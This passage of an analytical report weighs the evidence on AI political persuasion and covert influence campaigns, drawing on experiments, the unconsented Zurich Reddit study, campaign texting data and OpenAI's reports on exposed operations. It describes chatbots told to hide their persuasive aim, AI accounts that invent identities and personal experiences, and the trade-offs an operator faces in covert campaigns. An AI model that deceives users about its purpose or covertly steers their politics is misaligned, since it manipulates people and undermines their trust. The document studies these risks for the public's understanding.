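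In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after the experiments with debaters and canvassers. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. AI's remaining effect is small, but because it lasted for months, it is hard to explain as people telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

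Campaigns often need people to do something, such as vote. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than switching parties.

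The same group also tested political behavior in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), where conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and donate money. But the effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. A model that is good at changing survey answers may therefore not be as good at changing votes.

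### What a covert account can use

Much of AI's measured advantage comes from long, fact-filled replies to people willing to read them. A social media comment is too short for 37 claims, and its readers haven't agreed to a debate. None of these experiments tested a comment of one or two sentences; the shortest texts were about 150 words.

Articles and longer posts fare better. A static text has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so it matches the conversation's total effect if 50% more people read it. Reaching those extra readers is easier than getting strangers to discuss politics for nine minutes, so the advantage of conversation may not be worth pursuing for many campaigns.

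Private messages allow real conversation, but an account that poses as a person can't send 300 words in under a second without arousing suspicion. Operators who limit AI to human length and speed lose much of its advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these limits, people rated the AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or almost a third.

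An operator could avoid this trade-off by presenting the chatbot openly as AI and hiding only who runs it, perhaps behind a fake research institute or voter guide. Researchers haven't found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. The operator would still have to find people willing to talk politics with the chatbot, and the cost per persuaded voter depends largely on how hard those people are to find.

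## Do the effects carry over to covert campaigns?

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for a position in a conversation about that position. A covert operator could instead hide the argument inside a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

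Eight weeks of covert argument moved answers to a two-way policy question by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21. The percentages somewhat overstate the gap. In standard deviations, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 compared with 0.034).

People may have raised the topic too rarely for the arguments to accumulate, or the arguments may have been weaker because the chatbot had to slip them in. An average across the group can't separate these explanations. The open conversation also came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade. But an operator cares about the total effect, which was tiny here. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

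### Hiding the purpose

Hiding a chatbot's instructions seems to make it more persuasive once a conversation about the topic is under way. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues on which earlier experiments had found AI fairly persuasive. The chatbot was told to argue with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Opinions moved 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. They moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions.

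The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had been. The instructions did contain new information, but they revealed both that the chatbot was meant to persuade and that it was supposed to hide this. Learning that it was supposed to hide its aim may account for much of the instructions' effect.

*Just the facts* gives some reason to think so. When the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, its effect fell by an estimated 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. But the margin of error includes a drop of about 6 points, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

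Hiding the purpose may also help an operator get a reply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain were slightly less willing to take part when the outreach was meant to persuade them. The drop in the United States was similar but not quite statistically significant.

An operator seems to lose less by being open about the topic than by waiting for it to come up. The open conversation in the eight-week study still moved people by 21 percentage points, and all the British participants knew that "a campaign promoting this policy" had contacted them. These results favor hiding only the chatbot's sponsor. None of these experiments tested what happens when people learn that the sponsor is a foreign government.

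### The Reddit experiment

In the closest test of covert accounts, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The test ran from November 2024 to March 2025, without the participants' consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

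For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, had an LLM pick the best one and published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from their posting history. About 43% of the comments claimed some identity for their author, and 65% appealed to invented personal experience.

The team measured success in "deltas", which the forum's users award to comments that change their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. The team reported in a draft paper, which it later withdrew, that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters.

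This suggests that covert AI accounts can win arguments with real people who don't know they are in an experiment. But people post on this forum because they want someone to challenge their opinion, so the accounts had their attention from the start. The typical comment was 226 words long, and few readers elsewhere would read that much from a stranger. Awarding a delta is a public courtesy as well as a way to report a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

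The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning. Researchers are unlikely to repeat the experiment, so good evidence on covert accounts will remain scarce.

### How many people answer

Election campaigns have since shown how many people will talk to a political chatbot without being paid. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of US campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the November midterms. The campaigns loaded the chatbots with approved material, and a chatbot could hold thousands of conversations a day. One campaign got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli, who cites CBS. Of those who replied, 10% to 20%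 stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Compared with other reported figures, 1.7% seems fairly typical, or even good. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, a group supporting a Wisconsin Supreme Court candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, who puts the reply rate at 5% to 10%. But the same partner says that 2.5 million texts led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted many people several times.

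The claim that people stayed for an hour calls for some caution. The Vector Political partner also gave a figure of 10% to 20%, but for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which requires much less engagement than staying for an hour.

These campaigns had advantages that a foreign operator may lack, such as accurate phone lists and a real candidate. But an operator can lie about who is writing, and a message from an attractive stranger may get more replies than one from a virtual assistant.

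### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaign advertising. The comparison depends on two assumptions that favor chatbots.

In the survey experiment, both the chatbot and the video of the teacher raised support by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside the experiment, where people can ignore the video. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter would cost $100.

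The paper assumes that the chatbot's whole effect would carry over to a real campaign. A conversation cost $2.39 with a Prolific volunteer and $3.68 with someone who clicked on a Meta ad that offered no payment. At a 5% persuasion rate, that comes to $48 and $74 per person persuaded. But people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific volunteers did, so some of the effect would probably be lost.

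Using the experts' median answer instead of the lowest one, advertising would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen, Kalla and Le found in 2026 that chatbots running newer models had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a video. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third but remain well above $7. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than ads.

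Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68, and nearly all the rest went to finding someone for it to talk to. A free model would therefore hardly lower the cost, but one that was twice as persuasive would halve it.

Cost may not stop a state from running a covert campaign. Chen and colleagues estimate that the paid version of the Meta ad would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes if it reached 130 million American adults. At the prices in their small trial, this would cost about $4 million. But prices would rise at that scale, and Meta would have to overlook a foreign operator advertising to half the adults in the country. The trial ads also came from a university, which probably made people more willing to respond.

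### An illustration

The table combines the reply rate from the US texting campaign with the lasting effect from the British experiments. The resulting estimate illustrates what a covert texting campaign might achieve, but it is not a forecast.

| Step | Result | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People the operator texts | 100,000 | Invented |
| People who reply (1.7%) | 1,700 | One US campaign in 2026 |
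| People who stay (10% to 20%) | 170 to 340 | The same campaign |
| Lasting shift in each person who stays | 1.9 points | British volunteers, after five to ten months |
| Shift in the average of all 100,000 | About 0.003 to 0.006 points | Calculated |

None of the borrowed numbers comes from a covert foreign campaign. The 1.9-point effect may also be too high for an AI that has to pass as human. If the conversations instead took place just before an election and had the full immediate effect of 12.9 points, the average would move by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Even then, the campaign would have almost no effect on the outcome unless the race was extremely close.

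The calculation changes if the state controls a chatbot that people already use, because it doesn't have to find an audience. If the chatbot had 10 million users in the target country and moved opinion by 1 percentage point, as in the eight-week study, about 100,000 more people would take the state's side. This estimate already allows for users who never raised the topic. But a 1-point effect is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of that size, and nobody knows whether it would last. The state would also risk damaging a valuable product, since anyone could notice the bias by comparing the chatbot's answers with those of its rivals.

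### What exposed campaigns have achieved

Known operators mostly use AI to write posts, comments and articles. Investigators often rate their campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 to measure how far a campaign's content spreads beyond its own accounts. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and nobody else picks it up. A Category 2 campaign spreads to either several platforms or several communities on one platform. Category 3 content circulates in several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 content reaches the mainstream media. A campaign is in Category 5 if celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and in Category 6 if it triggers a policy response or calls for violence.

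None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above Category 2. The table shows ratings from OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports.

| Campaign | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone": defended the alleged leader of a Russian cult after his arrest in Argentina | Low Category 4 | Facebook posts with single-digit engagement; some articles in regional news outlets |
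| "No Bell": praised Russia and attacked Western countries in Africa | Low Category 4 | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites |
| "Fish Food": comments linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | High Category 3 | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch |
| Chinese posts about US data centers and tariffs | Category 1 | Little or no visible engagement |

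The two campaigns with the highest rating, Category 4, earned it by getting articles into real news outlets. "No Bell" used a fictional expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appears on 53 articles. The operator asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em dashes. AI made the articles easy to produce, but the campaign still needed editors who would publish them. A higher rating doesn't mean a larger audience, and "Fish Food" may well have reached more people than either Category 4 campaign.

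"Fish Food" also comes close to a natural experiment on attention. The operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, which came from an account with 827 followers. That gap is far larger than any difference between models in the persuasion experiments.

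AI seems to help operators more by increasing their output than by making it more persuasive. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked propaganda site that published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using AI. The articles remained about as persuasive as before.

### How far the record supports the skeptics

Tadepalli calls the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed "hilariously ineffective" and treats them as evidence that AI persuasion fails outside the laboratory. Tadepalli also points to the 2026 midterms, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans paid for about 90% of that, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The election result is weak evidence about chatbots, because the money went to ads rather than chatbot conversations, and a four-point polling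 error would hide any effect of the size discussed here.

The record of exposed campaigns is better evidence, but it leaves out campaigns that nobody caught. OpenAI mainly sees what people do with ChatGPT. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines. OpenAI might not have known about any of this if the user had never opened ChatGPT.

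Still, the campaign against Takaichi seems to have reached few people. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. A small campaign could escape notice more easily than one that reached millions, so undetected campaigns are more likely to be small.

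Reach is also a poor guide to persuasion. Nobody surveyed the people who saw tweets from the "Fish Food" accounts, and many of them may have followed those accounts because they already agreed. Even the most-viewed tweet could have persuaded nobody, and a long private exchange could change someone's mind without affecting a campaign's rating on the Breakout Scale.

The exposed operators also mostly ordered short comments in bulk, so their failure is weak evidence about what a campaign built on long conversations could do.

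Criminals have already built something similar. OpenAI describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that showed Indonesian men social media ads for a fake dating service. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers took over with help from ChatGPT. The scammers' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. An influence operation could copy the method, but the economics are much worse because a scammer can profit from a handful of victims who each lose a lot of money, while a political campaign has to persuade thousands of people to gain one vote from each.

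Some operations don't need to persuade anyone. "Trolling Stone" wrote comments on its own articles to make support for the alleged cult leader look spontaneous. That kind of deception still needs an audience, but intimidation may only have to reach its target. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described more than 100 tactics against critics, including a fake obituary and gravestone photos for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. The user also claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the complaints, but in November 2025 it found that X had restricted Hui's account.
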